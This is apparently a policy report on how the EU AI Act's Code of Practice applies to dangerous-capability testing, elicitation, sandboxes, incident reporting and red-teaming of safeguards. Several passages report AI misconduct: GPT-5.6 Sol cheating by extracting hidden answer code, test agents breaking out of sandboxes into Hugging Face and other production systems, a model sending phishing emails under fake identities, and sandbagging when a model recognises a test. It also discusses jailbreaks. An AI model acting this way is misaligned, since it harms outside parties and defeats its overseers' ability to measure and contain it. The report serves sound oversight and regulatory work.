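A cyber range needs no human participants, but many biological weapons scenarios depend on what a person can do in a laboratory with a model's advice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The study used a type of adeno-associated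 virus as a laboratory stand-in.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups got objectives but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

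The researchers' main measure, registered in advance, was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. AI users were 0.79 times as likely to finish, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This range is consistent with AI greatly reducing the chance of success, having no effect, or making success more than two and a half times as likely. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

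Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, and it therefore deserves less weight than the registered one. Together, the results make a very large boost from mid-2025 models unlikely and a small one plausible.

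They are much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because a better model might not have some of the faults that held participants back. In the DNA task, for example, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial also took a long time. Its laboratory phase lasted twice as long as the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example of adequate time, and the paper appeared almost six months after the last session. A developer that releases a new model every few months cannot repeat such a trial before each one. It will probably run a trial on an older model and then use benchmarks to argue that the new model is not much more dangerous. But Hong and colleagues found that models that outperformed experts on biology benchmarks had at most a modest effect in the laboratory,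 which is a reason to distrust that argument. Benchmarks could also understate the danger, if a model with a slightly higher score could get novices past the one obstacle that had stopped most of them.

Uplift studies could become quicker if teams used standard libraries of tasks instead of each designing its own. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies and include these libraries among the emerging solutions they describe in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*.

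### A score that depends on how testers treat cheating

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that produced three very different scores from one set of runs (METR, 2026). METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR then calculates a "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The measure is relevant to loss of control because a model that can do long research tasks alone could help to build its own successors.

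GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software, so the estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
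|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheats has a flaw. If METR counts them as failures, it treats the model as unable to solve tasks that it might have solved honestly. If METR counts them as successes, it credits the model with programming work that the model avoided. If METR discards them, it has no data for several of the longest tasks, and the resulting interval runs from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work.

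If a company had set a risk tier at 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached it would depend entirely on the scoring rule. METR had a standard rule before the test, so nobody could choose the most convenient number afterwards, but METR did not consider even the number that rule produced robust. It based its conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model would not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system of risk levels. This judgement is reasonable, but it is not based mainly on the test METR had set out to run.

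For loss of control, the cheating is itself evidence of how the model tends to behave. METR drew some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It added that it could become more worried if a future model cheated much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. On this view, both more and less cheating can be bad news, and a pre-release test alone cannot show whether a model that cheats less behaves better or has learned to avoid detection. METR agrees and argues that answering this question requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

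### From a score to a release decision

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a signatory must define risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A company whose model reaches the top tier therefore has to define a higher one. In its Framework, the company must also outline the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Each company chooses its own tiers and has to justify how those tiers keep the risk acceptable.

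Suppose Heron's developer has set a cyber tier at completing a simulated attack, on a range like The Last Ones, in at least half of all runs. Heron succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, which is below the tier, but the 95% interval for that result extends to 65%. The Code requires a safety margin that accounts for such uncertainty, including the possibility that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, that the model will improve later, or that someone will get round its safeguards. The Code does not prescribe a formula. If the developer required the whole 95% interval to lie below 50%, Heron could succeed in no more than one of ten runs. With 3 successes, the developer should treat the tier as reached or do many more runs.

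A company can still release a model that reaches a tier if its safeguards are strong enough to make the risks acceptable under Measure 4.2. If the company finds the risks unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will, it must restrict access or hold the model back as necessary while it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Heron's developer, for example, might offer advanced cyber functions only to vetted security firms and filter everyone else's requests. Its case for release would then depend mainly on evidence that the filter works, which a capability evaluation cannot provide.

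This arrangement is weak because the company writes the limits, runs most of the tests and decides what counts as acceptable. A company under commercial pressure could set its tiers high or redefine them when a model gets close. It would have to record the change and its reasons in its Framework, which the AI Office can read in full, so the regulator would at least know about it.

Governments can also influence the decision. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The Code allows such influence but requires the Framework to describe whether and how it affects the company's decisions.

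## Drawing out a model's full abilities without letting the test cause harm

A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier examples, asks it in a chat window how a criminal group might reach the hospital company's patient database. Heron writes a sensible list of steps, and the testers record a low risk because they decide the group could find most of it online. After the release, someone connects Heron to a terminal, where it can type commands, and leaves it running overnight, and it copies the database. The developer missed this risk because it tested Heron without a terminal.

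Evaluators use the term under-elicitation for testing that fails to bring out all of a model's abilities. A success shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might still succeed with different tools, more time or better instructions. Elicitation means drawing out the model's abilities so that a failure is more informative. In the European Commission's text of the Code, the aim of elicitation is to measure the full range of abilities "that can likely be attained".

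### Ways to strengthen a test

The simplest way to draw out more of a model's ability is to allow it more computing time per task. An agent, a model that works through a task in steps using tools, consumes tokens as it works, and the testers decide how many it can use before they stop it. If an attack has 32 steps and Heron needs a million tokens for each, a limit of 10 million ends every run near step 10, however capable Heron is. The 100 million tokens that the UK AI Security Institute allowed on its simulated company network would leave room for mistakes and fresh starts.

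Testers can also allow more attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, which evaluators write as pass@k, is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 10%, this gives 10% for one attempt, 41% for five and 65% for ten. A single-attempt score can therefore badly understate the risk.

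The formula can overstate the gain when applied to an average score. Suppose Heron averages 10% across ten hacking tasks. If it has a 10% chance of solving each task, ten attempts at each raise its expected score to 65%. But if it always solves one task and can never solve the other nine, its score stays at 10% however many attempts it gets. Testers therefore need to run the repeated attempts and look at the results for each task separately.

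Extra attempts also help an attacker only if the attacker loses little by failing and can easily recognise success. A hacker knows at once whether a stolen password works, but a novice with ten different laboratory protocols may not know which one is right, and each could take weeks to try. A pass@10 score is therefore a better guide to cyber risk than to biological risk.

The third way to draw out a model's abilities is to give it better tools and supporting software. Without a terminal or a code editor, a model can describe an attack but can't carry it out. Testers also build scaffolding, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, returns the results of its actions and restarts it when it gets stuck. Good scaffolding also summarises earlier work when the record grows too long for the model to process at once. Without these summaries, the model may lose access to a password it found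 an hour earlier.

Prompting, or changing the wording of the instructions, costs much less. Testers read the failed attempts, work out what went wrong and rewrite the instructions. But the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before 2025, warns that testers can overestimate a model's abilities if they tune their methods on the same tasks they later score. The institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

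Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples from the field being tested, and it can bring out knowledge that ordinary prompts do not reach. It takes more time and skill than prompting, so it matters most where attackers could fine-tune the model too, for instance because the developer has published the weights.

Finally, testers can use a helpful-only version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. An ordinary model may refuse eight of ten dangerous tasks and solve the other two. Its score of 20% doesn't show whether it could have solved the tasks it refused, and a user who got past the refusals could get a different result. Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, evaluation teams get access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists.

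Testers cannot try every combination of these techniques, and the institute acknowledged that it was a long way from getting as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. The maximum is also not always the right target. For a scenario about an inexperienced attacker, the institute recommends prompts that such a person would write, perhaps taken from recorded conversations with similar users. A company needs to measure both the maximum and what a novice could get, because the difference shows how much more dangerous the model would become if someone shared a better method with novices.

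Uneven elicitation can also distort comparisons. If a company spends months refining its prompts and scaffolding for one model and reuses them unchanged on a newer one, the newer model may score below its actual ability. The company could then wrongly conclude that the newer model is "similarly safe or safer" and skip outside testing.

### The two minimum tests in the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention elicitation. The closest it comes is requiring protocols that reflect the state of the art. Appendix 3.2 of the Code explicitly requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation in every full assessment and to pass two minimum tests.

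One approach is for the developer to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it in the relevant scenario could. The criminal group in Heron's scenario has no experienced hacker, but it can pay for computing time, download free agent software and copy prompts that others have shared. Heron's developer must do at least as much. For a scenario about a hostile state, it would have to assume skilled engineers and a far larger budget. If the developer publishes Heron's weights, it must also test a version without refusals.

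This minimum is hard to apply because nobody knows exactly what attackers can do. A company can study past incidents, but better agent software may appear a month after the release and reach every attacker at once. Partly for this reason, the Code requires a safety margin when a company compares results with its risk tiers.

The other minimum is to test the model under the conditions in which people will use it, including equivalent scaffolding and tools. These conditions include uses in products that the company plans or is considering, and in products already built on similar models, if the company knows of them and cannot rule out the same use of its own model. Suppose Heron's developer sells only a chatbot and a programming interface, while other firms already build coding agents on rival models. Customers could build such agents on Heron, so the developer has to test it with access to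 a terminal.

This second minimum matters even if nobody has bad intentions. An ordinary customer may give an agent broad access to company files and ask it to tidy them up, and the agent may do damage the customer never wanted. A test that only imitates criminals would miss this.

A company that meets both minimums must still meet the general requirement. Even if the likely attackers are unskilled and the planned product is simple, the company must use state-of-the-art methods to minimize the risk of under-elicitation.

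### What eight developers disclosed

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers' elicitation with Appendix 3.2. Only three had reported any elicitation methods.

| Method | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time and attempts | Flexible token limits in cyber tests, five attempts in a virology test | Twelve attempts in cyber tests | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests |
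| Tools and scaffolding | Both, in cyber tests; tools also in weapons tests | Tools in cyber tests, scaffolding "where relevant" | Both, in cyber tests |
| Prompting | Revised after study of failures in weapons tests | "Where relevant" | In weapons and cyber tests |
| Helpful-only version | In weapons tests | "Where relevant" | None listed |

The entry is "where relevant" because OpenAI's system card, the document that a company publishes about a new model, did not specify which evaluations used custom training, scaffolding or special prompts. A reader could not tell whether a low score for biological risk came from a version of the model that refused half the questions.

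Testers can divide the same amount of time into many short attempts or a few long ones. In its tests of machine-learning research, Google DeepMind reported 43 runs of 45 minutes in one set-up and 16 runs of two hours in another, or about 32 hours each. Short runs favour a model that often gets lucky, while a model that can recover from mistakes does better with long ones.

The institute's entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned". The comparison covers only what developers reported, so these companies may have done elicitation without reporting it. The entry doesn't prove a breach of the Code either, because Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not signatories, and a signatory owes its detailed account of elicitation to the AI Office in a Model Report that need not be public. xAI's silence is more awkward, since it signed the safety chapter. All eight models are now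 old, so the comparison records practice in the duty's first months and is a poor guide to late 2026. Still, outsiders have little reason to trust a reassuringly low score from a company that does not explain how hard it tried to get a higher one.

### Models that recognise a test

More time and better tools do not help if a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Tests often have recognisable features, such as a small network with no ordinary users or a task with one neat answer. Developers also train models by scoring their attempts at huge numbers of tasks, which can reward models for attending to what a scorer is likely to accept.

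A model that recognises it is being tested can look safer than it is, in ways that depend on what the test measures. In a test of conduct, it may follow the rules more carefully than it would for a customer. In a test of dangerous abilities, it may perform below its real level, which researchers call sandbagging. A model may do this without any long-term plan, for example if it treats a question about nerve agents as a check on its caution and deliberately gives a poor answer.

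The Code's definition of deception includes a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing". Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to minimise this risk with techniques that are at least state of the art. It does not require them to eliminate the risk, which probably nobody could do at present. The Code also lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk, so companies must consider that ability when identifying risks, even if no test has gone wrong.

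In one experimental training run, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, saw signs of test awareness rise from 2% to 20.6%. A model can be aware of a test without showing it, so a count of visible signs may underestimate awareness.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Their attention to the test seems to have led them to go outside it for a better score, rather than to hold back. Developers therefore have to guard against models that will do almost anything to pass a test, as well as models that deliberately underperform (sandbagging).

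### When a test reaches real systems

Testers who follow all this advice end up with a capable agent that has hacking tools, plenty of time and few safeguards. They need such an agent to measure the model's abilities well, but it could cause harm outside the test environment, and several such agents got out in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI ran its tests without safeguards against high-risk activity to find the upper limit of its models' cyber abilities, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* (2026). The company described the test environment as highly isolated, with restricted network access. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the agents got online through an unknown flaw in a package-cache proxy, a server that supplies software packages to machines without direct internet access. They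 then entered Hugging Face's production systems to look for solutions to the benchmark. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. It is probably no coincidence that the weak point was a service that gave the agents useful tools, since every such service makes a test more realistic but also adds another possible way out.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' production systems. A misconfiguration had connected supposedly closed environments to the internet, and the models got in through weak passwords or access points that required no login. Few ordinary checks would have caught this. If the three incidents had been spread randomly across the 140,000 runs, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including one.

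The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident in tests between 25 and 28 July, when agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (Wright 2026, *AI Round-Up*). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute tested with its cyber filters off, took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created fake identities and sent phishing emails to try to persuade a developer to approve malicious code for a real open-source project. The institute's sandbox failed, but its monitoring detected the traffic leaving the network, and the institute contained the incident within about an hour.

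The year's other cases include tests that the security company Irregular ran for Meta and Google, so the problem extends beyond one developer or one laboratory's engineers.

On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations as a result. It had also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A company can reasonably halt evaluations while it repairs its sandboxes, but its duty to evaluate continues. If the halt continues, a signatory has to delay its next release or show that one of the Code's narrow exceptions to independent testing applies.

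The AI Office also reacted, sending its first formal requests on 24 August to ask leading laboratories about their security practices. According to Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, the Commission had found the voluntary information from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, and it also asked about external evaluations and the monitoring of model use.

### What the Code requires of a sandbox

The Code mentions sandboxes only briefly. Appendix 4.4 lists "virtual machines and code execution isolation" as ways to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out of the company. A virtual machine is a simulated computer inside a real one, meant to isolate whatever runs on it. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objective.

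This rule is meant to protect the model from theft, including theft by the model itself, and not to protect a hospital or a software company from an agent under test. An agent could break into someone else's server while its own weights stayed in place, and the developer could still argue that its sandbox met Appendix 4.4. Article 55(1)(d) has the same limit, because it covers the cybersecurity of the model and its physical infrastructure.

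The argument would not help the developer much. A cyber evaluation that could attack strangers is a use of the model, so the company has to judge the risk acceptable under Measure 4.2. Measure 5.1 also requires suitable safeguards throughout the model's life, but the Code leaves the company to work out what this means in practice. An explicit rule would help by requiring live monitoring, limits on outgoing connections and a quick way to stop every agent. The UK institute's experience suggests that monitoring deserves as much attention as sandbox containment.

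### Whether a breach during testing must be reported

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55(1)(c), which obliges providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The article sets no deadline in days, but Measure 9.3 of the Code requires a signatory to send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. A reasonably likely link between the model and the breach is enough to require a report. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must update its report at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report within 60 days of the resolution, and it must keep its incident records for at least five years.

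OpenAI appears to have met the five-day limit after the Hugging Face break-in. It concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and on 23 July a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission. The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Anthropic also informed the Commission before going public. Neither company's notification establishes whether the law required a report.

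One difficulty is that a cyber breach may not count as a serious incident. Article 3(49), quoted in DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Cyber breaches are not listed, so an agent that enters a server, reads some files and leaves may have caused none of these harms, although stealing patient records might well infringe fundamental rights.

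The Code lists a serious cybersecurity breach separately, but its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. A signatory could therefore argue that it must report a breach only if the breach also causes a harm listed in Article 3(49). The five-day rule would then only shorten the deadline for some incidents it already had to report. This reading seems narrower than the drafters intended, since they gave cyber breaches their own entry. A company that has not signed the Code has a stronger case for the narrow reading, because only the statute binds it.

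The other difficulty is timing, because the Act excludes research and development before release. This exclusion covers testing, except in real-world conditions, so specialists doubt that the Act applies to these breaches, according to Hardwareluxx. A Commission official took the opposite view in the Euronews report, saying the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also notes that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

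The exception for real-world testing helps the Commission less than it first appears, because the phrase suggests a test that someone chose to run outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI chose to test on Hugging Face. The Commission has a stronger case if one of the models involved is already on the EU market, because the provider then owes the reporting duty for that model and can hardly suspend it by calling one use a test. For a model still headed for the market, the Commission can point to the continuous duty in its guidelines and to signatories' commitment to report incidents throughout the model's lifecycle. The case is weakest for a research model that the company never intends to sell.

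Companies also have to decide how serious a breach must be before they report it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident at RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers had disclosed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit flaws. OpenAI also did not report an incident in which its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read "serious incident" fairly narrowly, and says the law is not entirely clear about the threshold.

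A failed break-in may count only as a near miss, for which the Code sets no separate reporting deadline. A near miss can still require the company to reassess its model, but the AI Office may then learn of it only through an updated Model Report. Signatories risk little by reporting doubtful cases within five days, since under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

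## Adversarial testing of a model's safeguards

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier examples, wants to release it with a filter that blocks advanced hacking requests from everyone except vetted security firms. The developer can find out whether the filter works only by having capable people try to get past it.

### What the Code adds to Article 55

Article 55(1)(a) makes adversarial testing compulsory, but its only indication of how hard a provider must try is a reference to the state of the art. The Code is more demanding. Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's text requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its two examples of such pressure are fine-tuning attacks, which train the safeguards away, and jailbreaking, which gets a model to give help that its developer meant it to refuse.

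Appendix 3.3 requires the breadth and depth of the tests to match how far the developer relies on each safeguard when it judges the risk acceptable. Heron can complete the whole simulated attack used in its capability evaluation, so the filter needs the most thorough test the developer can manage. A light test would be enough if Heron had failed at every step, because the release would then be safe enough without the filter. If the developer also counts on account bans to stop persistent attackers, it has to test the bans too.

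The tests must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and take into account how far the safeguards work as planned, how far anyone has bypassed or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Judging the likelihood of change requires a forecast, so a good result on release day is not enough.

The Act leaves some doubt about whether developers must test filters that sit outside the model. The Code removes that doubt for signatories, because Measure 5.1 lists input and output filtering among the safeguards and Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test safeguards. The Code also uses "red-teaming" for mock break-ins at the company's own networks and buildings. These exercises help protect the model from theft, and a company cannot count them as tests of what the model will do for its users.

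### Setting up the exercise

Informal attempts to trick a chatbot sometimes find real faults, but when they find nothing, the developer learns little, because nobody decided beforehand who the attacker was meant to be or what would count as a success. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) therefore recommends that developers first write down what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. The next steps are to list the safeguards, gather evidence about them, plan regular reassessments and decide whether all this is sufficient. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turn these steps into a detailed plan for an imaginary developer.

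The plan starts by defining the attacker as a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The criminal group in Heron's scenario might have more money and several members, so Heron's testers would need a larger budget.

The developer also has to decide what the testers attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing both the model alone and the full system with its filters. Testing the full system shows what an ordinary user could get from it. But a strong filter can hide weak safeguards in the model itself, which matters if the developer later gives some customers access without the filter.

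Rules of engagement set out what testers may do. Clymer and colleagues let testers send any input in any order, but testers cannot break the law, so experts estimate what illegal methods would add. Testers who kept losing their accounts to bans would produce little data. Under their plan, testers therefore keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. For Heron, the rules would also have to keep every hacking target inside the sandbox.

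Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more competent than the expected attackers, have at least the same resources, earn large sums if they succeed and hold no shares in the company. Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. Both are necessary because someone who is very good at getting past filters may be unable to tell whether the laboratory protocol the model produces would work.

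Experts write the harmful requests before the test starts. Graders then mark each answer on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from a version of the model without safeguards. The developer should also set the passing mark in advance, or it will be tempted to decide afterwards that an embarrassing answer was not harmful. Graders should grade severity separately. If Heron explains in general terms how criminals steal passwords, that is a minor failure, while a working attack on the hospital company's software would be a critical one, even if both answers score 1.

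When testers get past a safeguard, the developer repairs it and has it tested again, preferably by new people with new requests, because the repaired safeguard may block the old attacks and little else. For the same reason, under Clymer and colleagues' plan, the developer does not train its safeguards on the red team's attempts, except through the routine patching it would also do after release.

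### Experts, software, bounties and open exploration

Expert teams give the deepest results. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described two ways to use them. In scenario-based probing, experts check whether a model will help with each step of a defined plan, such as a particular crime. In goal-based probing, they start with a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model can take them. The institute warned that expert red teaming covers fewer areas than automated tests and usually tries each scenario only once. It can therefore show that a failure is possible but rarely how often it would happen.

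Automated attacks can test a model far more widely, because software can produce thousands of attempts and repeat them after every change to the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an automated technique from February 2026 that generates jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. Grading the results remains a weakness. If another model marks the answers, it may mistake a confident but useless recipe for a dangerous one, or miss a harm that only a specialist would notice.

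Public bounties pay outsiders for each weakness they report. They attract people with unusual ideas, can run for months and cost little in prizes when nobody succeeds. But if nobody reports a weakness, the safeguards may be strong, or the prize may be too small and the people who found a weakness kept it or sold it. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer deals with this by buying jailbreaks on the black market once the price falls to what a novice might pay. The Code mentions bounties as a way to monitor a model after release, so a company could hardly rely on a bounty alone to meet Appendix 3.3 before release.

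These methods all test for failures that somebody has thought of. Measure 3.2 therefore also requires signatories to do open-ended testing to identify unexpected behaviour. Exploring without a fixed target is the best way to find a harm that nobody wrote a scenario for, but it does not yield a failure rate. The Frontier Model Forum says developers should also test ordinary use.

### Scoring a safeguard

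The simplest score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. It depends heavily on who chose the attempts. Against the same filter, a thousand clumsy requests might succeed 0.5% of the time and ten expert ones 80%. The rate is close to meaningless on its own, but it is useful for comparing two models under identical attacks, or one model before and after a fix.

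The number of hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of harmful requests, is a better measure of the effort an attack takes. Someone who has one succeeds on nearly every request instead of having a small chance on each. But the measure depends on the skill and luck of a few people, and it goes out of date when somebody builds a tool that automates their work.

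Neither score penalises a filter that blocks everything, so developers also have to count false refusals, which are harmless requests that the safeguards reject. Even a low error rate can produce many of them. Suppose Heron receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and its filter blocks 99% of the dangerous requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It stops 990 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Many of the harmless ones would come from security staff trying to protect their own networks. False refusals on this scale are also a safety problem, because they will put the developer under pressure to loosen the filter.

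SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tests 52 models from 10 major developers for both kinds of error in biology. Refusal rates for dangerous queries ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. The queries were direct questions, so even a model that refused nearly all of them might still give a skilled attacker dangerous information.

### What an unbroken run of defences can show

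Suppose testers try 300 times to get past Heron's filter and never succeed. The filter could still let through about 1% of such attempts. If it did, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of stopping all 300, so at the usual 95% confidence level the testers can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate that remains plausible after n unsuccessful attempts is about 3/n.

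A failure rate well below 1% may still be too high, because attackers can keep trying. If a filter fails 0.1% of the time, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000, using the formula for repeated attempts from the discussion of elicitation). The table combines the two calculations.

| Test attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest failure rate still plausible | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
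|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

Heron's developer would thus need about 58,000 attempts without a single safeguard failure to be confident that an attacker with 1,000 tries has at most a 5% chance of success. Software could make that many attempts quickly, so the last row looks achievable.

A low failure rate in testing is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because extrapolating from it assumes that attempts are independent and that attackers' attempts resemble the testers'. Neither assumption is likely to hold. If software produces 58,000 variations on twenty ideas, and the filter recognises all twenty, the test has effectively tried only twenty things. A human attacker also learns from each refusal, drops what doesn't work and builds on what nearly did, so the hundredth attempt can be much more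 likely to succeed than the first. Attackers also share their methods, so a single discovery can raise the safeguard's failure rate for everyone from almost nothing to almost 100%, and no number of failed attempts by other methods would have predicted it.

Testers can prove that a safeguard has a weakness by finding one, but they can never prove that it has none, because they cannot try every possible input. If they find nothing, this shows only that these testers did not find a weakness with the methods and time they had. The AI Security Institute judged in 2024 that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Better science would reduce much of the uncertainty but could not remove all of it.

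### How much effort the best safeguards demand

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The answers its testers extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Getting past safeguards had become much harder, though. The institute measured how long an expert took to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The improvement came after several companies added layers of defence, such as Anthropic's classifiers, which screen conversations in real time. The comparison shows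 what a company can achieve, but it covers only two systems in one of the best-defended areas, so the results may not be typical.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives other figures from the institute's work that show uneven protection. Biological misuse took five hours to unlock, while other harmful content took 10 minutes. A company that reports only its biology results would give a misleading impression of its safeguards against cyberattacks. The institute suggests that the gap exists partly because requests with few harmless uses are easier to block. Hacking requests are harder to block because defenders ask many of the same questions as criminals.

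The institute found a very weak correlation between a model's ability and its robustness to attack (R² = 0.097), with differences in ability accounting for less than a tenth of the differences in robustness. It measured ability by the model's score on GPQA, a standard test. It measured robustness by how often a selection of attacks succeeded against the model. The attacks came from the Agent Security Challenge, a large public competition that the institute studied with the company Gray Swan AI. Because the attacks were a selection, their success rates can be used to compare models but do not show how well a typical contestant did. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences. For a regulator, this means that a weak safeguard on a strong model usually reflects the company's choice about resources.

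All these results are at least a year old, and the automated technique of February 2026 may have reduced the hours an attacker needs. They also measure only how long experts took to obtain answers, so they don't show whether a novice could have used those answers.

### From hours of effort to a release decision

"Sufficiently robust" in Measure 5.1 has to mean that a safeguard makes misuse difficult enough, for the attackers in question, to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If experts can defeat every safeguard, requiring an unbreakable one would stop signatories from releasing any model whose safety depended on a safeguard. Whether seven hours of an attacker's work is enough depends on what the attacker gains from it.

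Clymer and colleagues propose a way to calculate this. Each tester's results become a curve that shows how many harmful requests they had fulfilled after a given time. The developer combines the curves into an estimate of E(r), the time an attacker loses to the safeguards while getting answers to r requests. If an attacker without this obstacle makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. The safeguards delay the attacker's progress without changing it otherwise:

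p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

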